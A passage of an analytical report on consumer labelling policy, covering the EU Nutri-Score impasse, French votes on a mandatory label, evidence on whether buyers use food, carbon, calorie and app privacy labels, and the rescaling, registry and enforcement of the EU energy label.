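A compulsory label would have dealt with both kinds of exit, and for a few years one seemed likely. The European Commission promised to propose one in its Farm to Fork strategy, published on 20 May 2020. A single EU label would also have spared companies from using a different scheme in each country.

Graded labels did well in the public consultation, which ran from December 2021 to March 2022. The European Parliament's *Proposal for a harmonised mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling* reports 3,225 responses. Asked which kind of label was most likely to change what people buy, 83% of academic institutions, 72% of consumer organisations and 69% of citizens picked one that grades a product's overall nutritional value. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures don't measure public opinion.

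According to Oberlé, the Commission was due to propose the label by the end of 2022. People then expected a proposal in 2023, but the Commission's work programme for 2024, published that October, did not include one. In June 2024 the health commissioner, Stella Kyriakides, told ministers that member states' views were too polarised for the Commission to make a proposal. She also wanted more evidence on how labels affect what consumers do. Several ministers had just disagreed about whether to have a compulsory label and whether to use Nutri-Score.

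Italy led the opposition. It argued that Nutri-Score penalises traditional regional products such as cheese, according to Mediapart's *Les supercheries des grandes marques pour échapper au nouveau Nutri-Score* (2024). The formula does count salt and saturated fat against cheeses, including traditional ones. Italy developed its own label, NutrInform Battery, which shows the energy, fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt in a portion as a row of bars like battery levels. It gives no overall grade, so cheese cannot get a low one. Germany's government, by contrast, told parliament in 2024 that Nutri-Score was very suitable for compulsory use across the EU, according to Bundesregierung's *Nutzen des Nutri-Scores vor dem Hintergrund seiner Bekanntheit*.

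Campaigners blame the food industry. Audrey Morice of the consumer group foodwatch told Mediapart that industry lobbying had delayed the label in several countries and weakened it in those that had adopted it. Food companies clearly fought the label, but it's harder to say how much their lobbying affected the Commission, because the split between governments could have blocked the plan anyway. Lobbying and the split are also hard to separate, since the Italian government was making the same case as Italian cheese producers.

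The Commission's internal papers might show why the EU label plan stalled, but it has refused to release them. From 2023, foodwatch requested the Commission's impact assessment, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinion on the quality of that assessment, and the minutes of related meetings. In *EU Commission sued for secrecy over ditched food label plan*, Iraola Iribarren quotes the Commission as saying that even partial disclosure would "seriously undermine its ongoing decision-making" by exposing it to outside pressure. So the Commission was still treating the decision as open, although campaigners considered the plan dead.

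In October 2024 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, ruled that the refusal was maladministration. The Ombudsman can't force an institution to comply, and the papers stayed secret. The campaign group Access Info Europe then made its own request and took the Commission to the EU's General Court in 2025. Foodwatch joined the case that September, as it describes in *Why did Nutri-Score vanish from the agenda?*.

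The court dismissed the case on 8 April 2026 without deciding whether the public should see the papers. foodwatch's *Food-Labelling Case Exposes Risks on EU Transparency Rules* (2026) explains why. EU law lets an applicant sue if an institution misses its deadline for answering an appeal against a refusal. The Commission missed the deadline by almost two months, then sent a second refusal just before Access Info filed its case. The court held that the case was inadmissible because Access Info should have challenged that late reply. On 13 July, Access Info Europe (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The Commission had still not disclosed the papers, more than three years after the first request.

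### France tries by itself

France had asked the Commission many times for a compulsory label. When none came, some members of its parliament tried to impose Nutri-Score at home, although EU food law lets a country recommend an extra nutrition label but not require one. In the explanatory note to one amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, its supporters acknowledged that it contravened European law and said they aimed to draw the authorities' attention to the issue. That amendment would also have made companies pay a levy unless they displayed the label.

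On 7 November 2025 the Assemblée voted to make Nutri-Score compulsory as part of the social security budget for 2026. The Senate removed the measure. Supporters tried to restore it with an exemption for foods that carry an official national or European quality mark, as many traditional cheeses do. On 3 December the Assemblée rejected this version by 120 votes to 117.

Nearly all the socialists who had voted for the exemption went on to support a text that contained it, but few of the conservatives did. *Ont-ils voté ce qu'ils ont dit ?*, a vote-by-vote study by ExpectPatient, a patient research firm that supports the label, covers eight members of the conservative Droite républicaine group who had backed the exemption and then voted on 3 December. Seven of them voted against all four texts that contained it, whereas 15 of the 16 socialists who had backed it supported at least one. The conservatives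 may have had other objections, such as the conflict with EU law, and the study warns against treating a mismatch between words and votes as proof of double-dealing.

The French government has been less keen on Nutri-Score than the label's supporters in parliament. The revised formula was due to apply from January 2024, but France adopted it only in March 2025. One member of the Assemblée nationale has accused a former economy minister of trying to block it. The national nutrition strategy of February 2026 plans trials of wider voluntary use, on unpackaged food and in restaurants. In *Expérimentation du Nutri-Score*, a written question to the health minister, Fait complained that the government had not published the decree needed to start them.

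Hercberg and other specialists meanwhile launched a petition for a compulsory label, which had passed 100,000 signatures by October 2026. LCP's *Nutri-Score* reported that members from eight parliamentary groups put forward similar amendments to the next social security budget that month. A parliamentary committee considered the petition on 7 October. Every group that spoke, including the far-right Rassemblement national, said it supported either the petition or a debate on it.

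On 22 October the Assemblée rejected the compulsory label again, this time by 63 votes to 62. The Rassemblement national members who were present voted against it, but supporters could have won without their votes, because only 28 of the 148 members who had signed the amendments took part.

The budget bill has continued without the measure. A committee rejected the whole bill on its second reading on 2 December 2026, and Marques (2026), in *Budget de la Sécu 2027*, thought the government might use its constitutional power to pass it without a vote. Nutri-Score remains voluntary in France, where companies have until March 2027 to print their new scores or remove the label.

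## Do buyers use labels, and do labels work without them?

When Migros dropped Nutri-Score, it complained that too few shoppers knew what the label was. If buyers are indifferent, companies and governments lose little by giving labels up. Buyers say in surveys that they use labels, but their purchases change much less than their answers imply. Labels may still work, because makers sometimes improve their products even when few buyers read the label.

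### What buyers say

In a 2024 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, 75% of people said that the energy label directly influences which home appliances they buy. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) describes a survey of 20,073 people in ten countries who had bought a labelled product in the previous two years. Of these, 62% said they had used the main energy information on the label, and 37% said they had used the pictograms about other features. Among recent buyers of white goods who had seen the label, about 90% said they had used it when deciding what to buy.

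These figures probably overstate the label's influence. Someone who chose a washing machine because it fitted under the counter may still truthfully report consulting the label. People also tend to give answers that reflect well on them. For example, they say they would pay more for a greener product when they don't have to pay, which economists call "hypothetical bias". *Effects of Carbon Reduction Labels* (Kortelainen, Raychaudhuri and Roussillon, 2013) cites a 2007 survey in which 54% of respondents said they were buying more environmentally friendly products than two years before, but its own analysis uses shopping records.

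### Five detergents with a carbon label

In May 2008 a British supermarket chain put carbon footprints on five of its own-brand laundry detergents. The footprints ranged from 600 to 850 grams of CO2 per wash. Kortelainen and colleagues do not name the chain, but the details match Tesco's trial. They had two years of purchases by 60,000 of the chain's loyalty card holders, covering 43 detergents, so they could follow labelled and unlabelled products before and after the labels appeared.

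Economic theory predicts that a product can sell for more once shoppers learn it is greener than they thought, so the researchers looked for a rise in the price per wash. They first compared the average price changes of labelled and unlabelled detergents over the same weeks and found almost no difference.

An average can hide opposite price changes, since a low footprint might raise one product's price while a high footprint lowers another's. To check for this, the researchers used the "synthetic control" method, which compares each labelled detergent with a weighted combination of unlabelled ones, chosen to resemble it before the label was introduced. The combination's later price shows roughly what the labelled detergent would have cost without the label.

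One of the five, for example, was a 1.5-litre bottle of non-biological liquid, enough for 17 washes. The method searched for unlabelled detergents with the same form, size, brand type and discount pattern. The resulting twin was 97.3% one similar detergent, with small amounts of others, and had 17.03 washes. The prices of the bottle and its twin moved together both before and after May 2008. None of the other four labelled products diverged in price from its twin either.

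The researchers also checked whether the labelled detergents had gained a larger share of the cardholders' spending. They estimated a small increase, well within what chance could produce. They trusted this estimate less than the price result because they could not see what the same people bought in other supermarkets. The label also appeared during the financial crisis, when shoppers may have had less money to spend on green products.

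They blamed the label's design. The label was on the back of the packet and gave a number without showing whether it was good. In an earlier interview study they cite, one person said, "I've no idea what 260 g of carbon looks like." That was the figure Tesco gave for a glass of its orange juice. To judge a detergent, a shopper had to look through 43 products to find the five with labels, then compare the figures.

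Kortelainen and colleagues model a label's value to a shopper as *θu(G) − C*, where *G* is the CO2 saved by choosing a product, *u(G)* is the satisfaction from that saving, *θ* is how much the shopper cares about the environment, and *C* is the effort of finding and comparing labels. *C* rises with the number of products on the shelf. If shoppers fully compared the labels, the detergent with the lowest footprint would gain the largest price premium. If they took any carbon logo as a good sign, all five would gain the same premium. If *C* is larger than *θu(G)*, shoppers ignore the label and no price changes, which fits the result.

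A rough calculation suggests that ignoring the label could be sensible. The best and worst labelled detergents differed by 250 grams of CO2 per wash, or 4.25 kilograms over a 17-wash bottle. At an illustrative price of £50 per tonne of CO2, that difference is worth about 21 pence. Even a shopper who cares about the climate might not check 43 packets for a benefit that small.

Jibonayan Raychaudhuri, one of the researchers, said in a summary from the University of East Anglia that a simple mark of approval or a traffic light on the front of the packet would be more likely to influence shoppers. The detergent study couldn't test this because all five products had the same design.

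### Food labels in real shops

Unlike the detergent label, Nutri-Score is on the front of the packet and uses colours to show whether the grade is good. In 2016, before France chose an official label, its health authorities asked researchers to test Nutri-Score against three rival labels in ordinary supermarkets. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

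The team picked 60 supermarkets at random from three chains. Ten stores tried each label, and 20 had none. Staff put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products in four categories: fresh prepared foods, pastries, breads and canned meals. The researchers analysed almost 1.7 million purchases by loyalty-card holders, comparing the last six weeks of the trial with the same weeks a year earlier. In a survey at some of the stores, they also asked shoppers to rank three foods by nutritional quality, first with only the table on the back of the packet and later with the label.

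| Label | Shoppers who noticed it | Ranked three foods correctly, before and during the trial | Purchases of the healthiest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score (one grade, A to E) | 48% | 56%, then 89% | Up 14% |
| SENS (one of four coloured symbols) | 46% | 65%, then 79% | No clear change |
| Nutri-Couleurs (a traffic light for each nutrient) | 31% | 61%, then 28% | Up 8%, less certain |
| Nutri-Repère (blue bars for each nutrient) | 37% | 61%, then 21% | No clear change |
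| No label | – | 55%, then 52% | – |

Nutri-Score was the best of the four labels and the easiest to understand, but it did little to change what shoppers bought overall. They bought more of the healthiest foods in each category without buying significantly less of the others. The labelled food they bought improved by only 2.5% on a standard nutrition scale, and the result was not significant at the usual 5% level. Most of the improvement came from prepared foods such as pizzas and quiches, which vary widely in quality. Breads are much alike, so shoppers gain little by comparing their grades.

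The effects were on average 17 times smaller than those in a comparable laboratory experiment. The laboratory participants chose from a catalogue, then chose again minutes later from the same catalogue with labels on every product, and they knew researchers were watching. The supermarket shoppers were buying food as usual, and some products had no label because manufacturers could opt out. Forecasts that rely on laboratory results are therefore likely too high. One such simulation estimated that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,680 deaths in France, and Dubois and colleagues suggest rerunning it with their smaller figures.

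Data on actual purchases in other countries are mixed. The review *Are Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labels Influencing Food Choices and Purchases* describes a study of 1,646 households in Ecuador, whose purchases of very sweet fizzy drinks did not improve significantly after traffic-light labels became compulsory. Another study found that 20,707 British households bought healthier food after retailers introduced labels, but attitudes to food may have changed over the same three years.

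Calorie labels have been tested in more trials. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Combining 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants, they estimated that labels lead people to choose 11 fewer calories (1.8%) in a 600-calorie meal, less than the calories in a teaspoon of sugar. They rated the certainty of this evidence as high. Eight studies that measured what people ate gave a larger estimate of 35 fewer calories, but most were short and done in laboratories, and the reviewers had little confidence in the result.

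A small cut could still be worthwhile across a whole population, because calorie labels reach millions of meals. Researchers could test this in England after April 2022, when restaurants, cafés and takeaways with at least 250 employees had to start showing calories. *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used purchase diaries from a panel of about 7,500 people to compare England with Scotland and Wales. The study left large chains out of the comparison group because many had adopted the labels across Britain.

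The study found no evidence of a change in the calories people bought. Its best estimate was an immediate fall of 96 calories per person per week, with a plausible range from a fall of 471 to a rise of 280. Before the law, people bought about 2,350 calories a week away from home, so the 1.8% cut estimated by Cochrane would be about 42 calories, which the study was far too imprecise to detect. Its result is therefore compatible with the Cochrane estimate but makes a much larger effect on buyers less likely. An earlier forecast for England assumed a cut of 47 calories per meal, four times the Cochrane figure, and still predicted that the policy would reduce obesity by only 0.31% over 20 years.

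### Privacy labels in app stores

The closest software equivalents of these labels are the privacy labels in app stores. Apple has required developers since December 2020 to state what data their apps collect and how they use it, and Google followed in July 2022. Both stores show this information in a short standard format that people often compare to a nutrition label.

Little is known about how many users look at app privacy labels. Lin (2023), in *Data Safety vs. App Privacy*, interviewed 12 Android users and 12 iPhone users about how well they understood the labels. Some Android users found Google's version informative, while others found it too vague. Android users generally liked its security section, which iPhone users wanted Apple to add. Interviews with 24 people can reveal confusing wording, but they can't show how often people read a label before downloading an app.

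Download figures suggest that some people read app privacy labels. *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2023) compared iPhone apps with Android apps, which did not yet have labels. According to slides by Tang, weekly downloads and revenue for iPhone apps fell 14–15% relative to Android, and fell further for apps that collected more private data. *App Privacy Label Disclosure and Demand* (2022) also reports that demand fell for apps whose labels revealed more sensitive data collection, and that developers of such apps were strategic about their updates.

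The 14–15% fall is much larger than the changes in food purchases. This may be partly because the label is on the same screen as the download button and many apps have a close substitute a few taps away. Apple also labelled every kind of app at once, whereas Tesco labelled five of 43 detergents. But the estimate depends on the assumption that iPhone and Android apps would have followed the same path without labels, which is hard to verify.

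The labels also depend on developers answering accurately. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) tracked more than 1.6 million apps from July 2021 to October 2022. Nearly two years after Apple introduced the requirement, only 70.1% had a label, and most of the increase came from new apps. Of the labelled apps, 41.8% declared that they collected no data. The researchers did not inspect the apps, but thought many developers had probably chosen this answer because they had to choose something. If so, a user who avoids an app because of its honest label may end up with one that is worse for privacy.

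### The case against compulsory disclosure

In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure is a poor way to regulate almost anything, from mortgages to surgery. They think disclosing facts almost never leads to better decisions, usually because people don't want to read the disclosure.

They think better design cannot fully solve this problem. Many decisions are complicated, and a short disclosure may leave out the details that make them complicated. Even a perfect label is only one of many. The designer of a carbon label thinks about that one label, but a shopper sees dozens of claims in every aisle and then gets privacy notices, insurance terms and bank letters at home. Nobody has time to read them all, so it is reasonable to ignore most of them.

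Ben-Shahar and Schneider also explain why governments keep adding disclosures. Disclosures cost governments little, few people object to them in principle, and they let lawmakers show that they have acted. That makes disclosure a tempting substitute for stronger measures, such as banning a dangerous product.

The detergent study fits this argument well, since its shoppers behaved as if reading was not worth the effort. The argument is also consistent with survey results. In the European Commission's survey, between 77% and 87% of buyers said the energy label had the right amount of information, but they were judging that one label, not everything else they had to read that week.

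The argument against labels is weaker for a short grade than for a long document. In the French trial, shoppers understood Nutri-Score and bought slightly more of the best-rated foods. The argument also mostly concerns readers, but a label may lead a company to change its product before any reader sees it. *Revisiting the Promise of Carbon Labelling* (Taufique, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers have studied shoppers much more than the companies that make, transport and sell the goods. Preliminary research suggested that labels could change these companies substantially even when consumers respond weakly.

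### How makers respond

The EU energy label divides washing machines into classes, and a machine just inside a class can use almost the same amount of electricity as one just outside it. If nobody cared about the classes, sales would be spread fairly smoothly across the thresholds between them. In *Energy labels in the European Union*, Kesselring (2025) found that sales were heavily concentrated around the thresholds, and that a new market segment had emerged at the highest one.

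Kesselring attributes the pattern to buyers who pay attention to the class but overlook smaller differences in energy use, which gives makers a strong reason to get each machine over the next threshold. *Consumer inattention, heuristic thinking and the role of energy labels* (2016), an experiment with about 5,000 households, supports the claim about buyers. Most participants valued a better class more than the difference in energy costs justified.

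Kesselring found that the label added no price premium to efficient machines and argues that competition prevented one, since a maker that charged more for a good class would lose customers to rivals in the same class. The European Commission similarly describes prices falling as more producers offer products in the higher classes. Buyers who never look at the label therefore get a more efficient machine without paying more for it.

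Kortelainen and colleagues treated a higher price as the sign of a successful label, and they found that the detergent label didn't change prices. But the washing machine label succeeded without a price increase, so their price finding is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. The case that the detergent label failed depends more on their finding that sales hardly changed, which they considered less reliable.

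A label can lead makers to improve their products even if only a few buyers use it. Suppose a company sells 100,000 washing machines a year, earning €50 on each, and its machine narrowly misses a better class on the label. Reaching that class would cost €2 per machine. If 5% of its customers would otherwise switch to a rival in the better class, the company earns €4.75 million without the improvement and €4.8 million with it. It improves the machine, and the 95% of customers who ignore the label benefit too. If only 3% would switch, the company earns €4.85 million without the improvement, so it leaves the machine as it is. The improvement is profitable when the share of customers who would switch is greater than its cost per machine divided by the original profit per machine, which here is 4%.

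Makers still respond to a label only if someone reads it, or if they believe someone does. That belief was enough for some chemical companies, but managers who see year after year that the label does not affect sales will probably stop worrying. But the readers need not be customers. EU law requires member states that subsidise appliances with an energy label to reserve the money for the two highest classes containing a significant number of products, or for classes above them. Four countries use this rule to decide which heating systems qualify for a lower rate of value-added tax. A maker whose boiler qualifies gains sales even if no buyer looks at the label.

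Food makers respond similarly when a label sets a clear limit. The United States began requiring trans fat on nutrition panels in January 2006, and lets makers print zero if a serving contains less than half a gram. Many changed their oils to get below that limit, though the label was only part of the reason, since bad publicity, lawsuits and restaurant bans also pushed them to change. Chile's octagons use the same kind of threshold.

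A calorie count has no such line, but England's restaurants could still have removed their highest-calorie dishes or made portions smaller. Kalbus and colleagues would have missed much of this because they collected calorie figures from retailers' websites only once, mostly between June and August 2022. A burger made smaller when the law took effect would have the same calorie count in their data before and after.

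Makers' responses to labels produce real but limited gains. The European Commission estimates that the energy label and the EU's minimum efficiency standards together saved the average household about €317 in 2024. It credits the label with 27% of the savings, or roughly €86, and the standards with most of the rest. The standards keep the worst products off the market. Ben-Shahar and Schneider fear that disclosure will replace direct rules of this kind, but here the EU used both. The label's share also depends on keeping the label up to date, because makers have less to aim for once most products reach the top class.

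Whether the sceptics are right about a particular label depends largely on how makers can respond to it or avoid it. Their case is stronger when a disclosure has no grade or threshold, when improvement is expensive, or when each reader must study a long text to benefit. This describes the chemical data sheets, the detergent footprint and possibly system cards. Labels can work even if few people read them when rival makers can cheaply reach a better grade and none can opt out. Danone could drop Nutri-Score when its scores fell, whereas a Chilean manufacturer had to change its product to remove the octagon.

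## How did the EU energy label stop telling products apart, and how was it repaired?

Once most products are in a label's top class, the label no longer encourages manufacturers to improve them or helps buyers choose between them. The EU energy label for refrigerators reached this point within ten years of its launch. The EU first added classes above A, which hid the problem, and its later repair is still unfinished.

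### How the scale filled up

*Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences* (Faure, Guetlein and Schleich, 2021) traces the label to a 1992 directive, which became compulsory for manufacturers and shops in 1995. The label had seven classes, from a green A to a red G, each with fixed energy limits.

The efficiency limits for each class stayed the same while makers designed more efficient refrigerators and separate EU minimum standards banned the least efficient ones. Before long, most refrigerators on sale were in the top classes.

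The EU added classes above A instead of tightening the limits, which would have turned an ordinary A into a C. It started in 2004 with refrigerators and some other appliances, and in 2011 it introduced a redesigned label that ran from A+++ to D. According to The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, products rated B or worse kept their class in 2011, while many products rated A moved up.

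*The Effect of Energy Efficiency Relabeling on Purchase Decisions* (Böning, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) describes the plus classes as a fix that people saw as "temporary". They probably appealed because they let the best makers advertise their progress without lowering anyone else's grade, whereas tighter limits would have pushed many products down from A.

The extra classes filled up too. After 2014 the minimum standards allowed no new refrigerator below A+, so A+ became the worst class in the shop. But it was still green, and the label still showed classes A to D below it, which no new refrigerator could have. A shopper could easily believe an A+ model was a good one.

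Under the plus classes, the market still shifted toward more efficient appliances. Faure and colleagues cite an estimate for eight EU countries that the 2011 label and the tighter standards together raised the market share of refrigerators and freezers rated A+ or better by 15 to 38 percentage points. But a ban on everything below A+ would have raised that share even if buyers had ignored the label.

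### Was "A+++" worth less than "A"?

Heinzle and Wüstenhagen tested the A+, A++ and A+++ classes on German consumers before the new label reached shops. People choosing between televisions gave less weight to energy efficiency when the scale included these classes than when it ran from A to G. Each group had fewer than 100 people. The plus classes were also new to them, which may explain part of the difference.

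CLASP, a non-profit that promotes efficient appliances, interviewed consumers soon after the label came out. Its *European Union Re-scales Energy Label* reports that about 30% disliked the new scale, and that a top class called "A+++" motivated people less than one called "A". CLASP was also arguing for a return to the old scale.

Faure and colleagues ran a larger test in 2018, when the EU had already decided to return to the A–G scale. They asked 1,099 people in Germany to imagine that their refrigerator had broken down and to choose between two replacements in each of six rounds. The refrigerators differed in size, price, warranty, customer rating and energy class. One group saw the old label, another saw the new one, and a third saw both. The refrigerators were equivalent across the groups, so a model labelled A+++ for the first group was labelled B for the second, and one labelled A+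 was labelled G.

The researchers estimated how strongly each feature, including price, affected which refrigerator people chose. Dividing the effect of a better energy class by the effect of a one-euro change in price gives how much more people would pay for that class. The researchers then predicted how many people would choose the best class at average German prices.

| Label shown | Best and worst class on offer | Extra people would pay for the best | Predicted share choosing the best |
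|---|---|---|---|
| Old | A+++ and A+ | €331 | 37% |
| New | B and G | €564 | 53% |
| Both | A+++/B and A+/G | €331 | 37% |

People valued the best refrigerator €233 more when its label said B on the new scale than when it said A+++ on the old one. It was only two classes above the worst refrigerator on the old scale, where both classes were green, but five classes above it on the new scale, where the worst class was red. People did not value the middle refrigerator any more when its label changed from A++ to E.

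Nobody had to buy the refrigerator they picked, so the amounts are probably too high. The comparison between groups is more reliable, since all three groups answered the same hypothetical question. The European Commission cites the study in its June 2026 report as research on actual market data from 2021, but the data come from this 2018 experiment.

### Back to A to G

*Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) ordered a return to a plain A to G scale and set rules to keep products from crowding into the top classes again. When the Commission introduces or rescales a label, it must set the classes so that it expects no product to be in class A on the first day and most models to take at least ten years to get there. If a technology is developing unusually fast, the top two classes should start empty.

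The regulation also requires the Commission to review a label for another rescaling if it expects the technology to improve further and estimates that 30% of the units sold in the EU are in class A, or that 50% are in classes A and B.

The new scale reached shops on 1 March 2021 for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and electronic displays such as televisions, and on 1 September for lamps. Shops had 14 working days to swap the labels on display. An appliance that had been A+++ might now be a B or a C.

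Böning and colleagues compared online sales of refrigerators and freezers at nine retailers in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy in the months before and after the change. The share of purchases going to models in the new classes F and G fell by about 10 percentage points. The researchers found no significant change in the better classes, though the share lost by F and G must have gone to them.

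These are preliminary results from a slide presentation. The sales data don't record which label a buyer saw, and some retailers took two or three months to switch. Covid lockdowns were also changing who shopped online. Still, the results are a useful check on the experiment because these buyers were spending their own money.

A rough calculation from the model counts in the slides suggests that the new scale separated products only slightly better than the old one. Before the change, 53% of the models were A++. Afterwards, 46% were F and 34% were E. Two models picked at random had different classes about 60% of the time on the old scale and about 66% of the time on the new one. The bigger change was in what the letter implied, since the most common class went from A++ to F.

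### Five years in the shops

By 2026 the new scale had worked well for some products and badly for others. The Commission reports that lamps, refrigerators and dishwashers have spread across the classes largely as the regulation intended.

Within six years of the 2019 review, 90% of the washing machine models in the EU's product registry were in class A, although the regulation had called for at least ten years before even half of models reached that class. When 90% of models share a class, at most 19% of randomly chosen pairs of models can differ in class. By that measure, the new washing machine label separates products far less well than the old A+++ label separated refrigerators.

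Displays have the opposite problem. They have improved more slowly than the Commission expected, and a quarter of registered models are in class G. The Commission thinks one likely reason is that both buyers and makers prefer large, high-resolution screens, which use more power.

The 90% figure for washing machines doesn't necessarily trigger a rescaling, because it is a share of registered models and the trigger depends on units sold. A model that sells 50 machines counts as much in the registry as one that sells 50,000. Makers don't have to report their sales, so the Commission usually needs other data to tell whether a label has reached the threshold.

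Rescaling is also slow. The labels that the EU revised in 2019 took four to five years from the start of the review to publication, and nearly two more to reach shops. For each product, the Commission has to study the market, develop a test method, consult governments and industry, assess the likely effects and notify the World Trade Organization. The European Parliament or the Council can still object afterwards. A new washing machine scale would take six or seven years on that timetable, about as long as makers took to fill the last one.

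That helps explain why the EU had revised only six of its 15 product labels by June 2026: those for displays, washing machines, lamps, refrigerators, dishwashers and tumble driers. It had also introduced two new ones, for commercial refrigerators and for smartphones and tablets. The Commission has missed the legal deadline for reviewing each of the other labels, which was August 2025 for most heating products and August 2023 for the rest. It attributes the delays to work on the product registry, court cases, Covid, the 2022 energy crisis and the renegotiation of the EU's product standards.

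Heating products had a later deadline because the plus classes still separate them and the EU expected the market to move slowly. On the current heating label, fossil fuel boilers can reach class A at best, and A+ to A+++ are for technologies that use renewable energy, which often cost much more. In 2017 the EU also still wanted to encourage people to buy the most efficient fossil fuel boilers, and an A helped to do that.

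### The product registry

The 2017 regulation also requires makers to enter each model in an EU database, the European Product Registry for Energy Labelling, before they sell it. A QR code on the new labels links to the model's public page. The database also holds technical documents that only the Commission and national authorities can see.

The Commission spent €9.5 million on the registry between 2017 and 2024. It had expected the registry to cost €3 million to build and €300,000 a year to run, or at most €5.4 million over those eight years. By 2024 the running costs were €1.9 million a year, more than six times the planned amount.

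The Commission based its estimate on a database for radio equipment, which had far fewer entries and no public part. It later added tyres to the energy label database, where they now make up 13% of entries, and introduced an electronic check on suppliers' identities.

Still, the registry has cost the Commission less than €5 for each of the roughly two million models it holds, whereas a single carbon footprint cost thousands of euros when Tesco was carbon-labelling its products. Manufacturers also pay to test each product and enter the data. In a Commission survey of 204 suppliers, 38% said that complying with the label rules now cost them more than before 2019, 28% said it cost less and 33% saw no change.

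The public part of the registry had 6.6 million visits in 2025, mostly from people scanning the QR code. The Commission admits that neither the public nor government buyers know the registry well. National authorities use it more and say it saves them time and effort on checks. The registry also lets anyone see when products are crowding together on a label's scale, which is how the Commission found this happening among washing machines.

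### Are the classes true?

Manufacturers generally test their own products and declare the energy class themselves. Only boilers need a certificate from an outside body. National authorities are supposed to catch false declarations once a product is on sale, and their checks find many problems.

In a joint project called EEPLIANT 3, authorities from 24 countries checked air conditioners, lamps, tumble driers, water heaters, space heaters and ventilators. They found problems with 82% of the products in shops and 97% of those online. The problems, which ranged from minor to major, involved the display of the label, the maker's declaration that the product complied, or the technical documents. The authorities also sent 265 products to laboratories, and 43% of them had energy performance problems beyond the permitted tolerance.

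These figures can't be read as rates for the whole market. Inspectors have little money and spend it where they expect trouble, so their samples contain a larger share of bad products than the shops do. If 10% of models on sale had a false class, and inspectors were seven times as likely to pick one of those as a correctly labelled one, about 44% of the products they tested would fail, close to what the project found. A true rate of 10% or 30% could produce the same result, depending on how well inspectors pick out the mislabelled models.

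The project also covered only six kinds of product, and it checked for documents required by the minimum standards as well as those required by the label. A product with missing documents may still have the right energy class.

The authorities could get a better estimate by testing products at random, but a laboratory test typically costs €1,000 to €10,000 per model. Testing 1% of the two million registered models would cost €20 million to €200 million. Between 2017 and 2024 the EU gave just over €20 million in all to support national checks and other work on implementing the rules.

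Countries recorded 3,147 in-depth inspections between 2017 and the end of 2025, or roughly one for every 640 models in the registry. Of those inspections, 57% found a breach. Most other checks are quick looks at labels and documents. In 2024 Germany inspected 73,000 products and Ireland 24,000, while some countries inspected between 10 and 100. In 2025 the Commission began legal proceedings against Portugal and Romania because they had reported no in-depth inspections for 2023.

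False and missing labels are common in some parts of the market, especially online, but the evidence doesn't establish how common they are overall. A maker considering whether to overstate a model's energy class also knows that an inspector is unlikely to test it. This makes the label less useful to honest makers, who pay for efficiency improvements that a rival can falsely claim.

### The vacuum cleaner label

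An honest declaration can still mislead if the test poorly reflects how people use the product. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the energy label for vacuum cleaners for this reason, in a case brought by the manufacturer Dyson.

The official test measured vacuum cleaners with an empty dust container. Dyson objected that some machines lose suction as they fill up, so a cleaner could earn a good class in the laboratory and perform worse at home. The court agreed that the label had to reflect energy use in normal conditions, which a test with an empty container did not measure.

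The judgment removed the label from every vacuum cleaner, including those that a better test would have put in the same class. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing a replacement.

Designing a test that avoids this problem is hard. Under the 2017 regulation, test methods should reflect how an average person uses a product and also give results that another laboratory can reproduce. Real dust and carpets vary, so a more realistic test tends to be harder to repeat. Makers can also design products to do well only in the test, and the regulation forbids software or hardware that changes a product's performance when it detects test conditions.

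Under the regulation's preamble, if a software update would make an appliance worse than its label states, the maker should also tell the owner, who should be able to refuse the update.

### What the 2026 proposal would change

On 24 June 2026 the European Commission proposed amending the regulation. Its *simplification and better use of digital options for energy and tyre labelling* (2026) estimates that the changes would save businesses up to €125 million a year in administrative costs, while adding €11.5 million in new ones.

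Much of the saving would come from printing fewer labels. Today every appliance comes with a printed label, usually inside the box, where the buyer finds it after paying. Under the proposal, the rules for each product would set how the label is supplied, and shops could ask for printed copies or show the label on a screen. APPLiA, the appliance makers' association, wanted labels to be digital by default. Other groups rejected this, and the Commission noted that nobody had studied how buyers of these products would respond to a fully digital label.

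Other changes would make the label harder to miss. Online shops would have to show the energy class in search results and the shopping basket as well as on the product's page. For products that people often order without seeing them in a shop, such as boilers and fitted kitchens, the seller would have to include the label in the contractual offer, according to *EU updates energy labelling rules* (2026) by BEUC, the European consumer organisation.

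The proposal does less about false declarations. Authorities could make a product less visible in the registry until its maker fixed the problem, and the European Commission would publish a report on national checks every four years, starting by July 2032. The proposal would not require outside certification or a minimum number of laboratory tests. The Commission's own reviewers said in the *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) that the draft analysis of non-compliance needed more work.

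When minimum standards ban the lowest classes, the current rules require the label to show those classes in grey, so that buyers can see that nothing on sale is in them. The Commission says this has proved difficult to put into practice and wants to drop the requirement. Without the grey, a buyer might again mistake the worst product in the shop for an average one, as buyers of A+ refrigerators could before 2021.

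The proposal would also relax the timetable for rescaling. Shops currently have to swap their labels within 14 working days. Suppliers could instead send out either label in the four months before the official date, and shops could sell stock with the old label for 12 months after it. The two scales could therefore appear in shops together for up to 16 months.

Faure and colleagues had recommended the opposite, because people who saw both labels gained nothing from the new one. But their participants saw both labels on the same refrigerator, with an explanation of how the classes matched. In a shop, one machine would have the old label and the next would have the new one. The Scrutiny Board asked the Commission to analyse how this overlap would affect buyers' choices.

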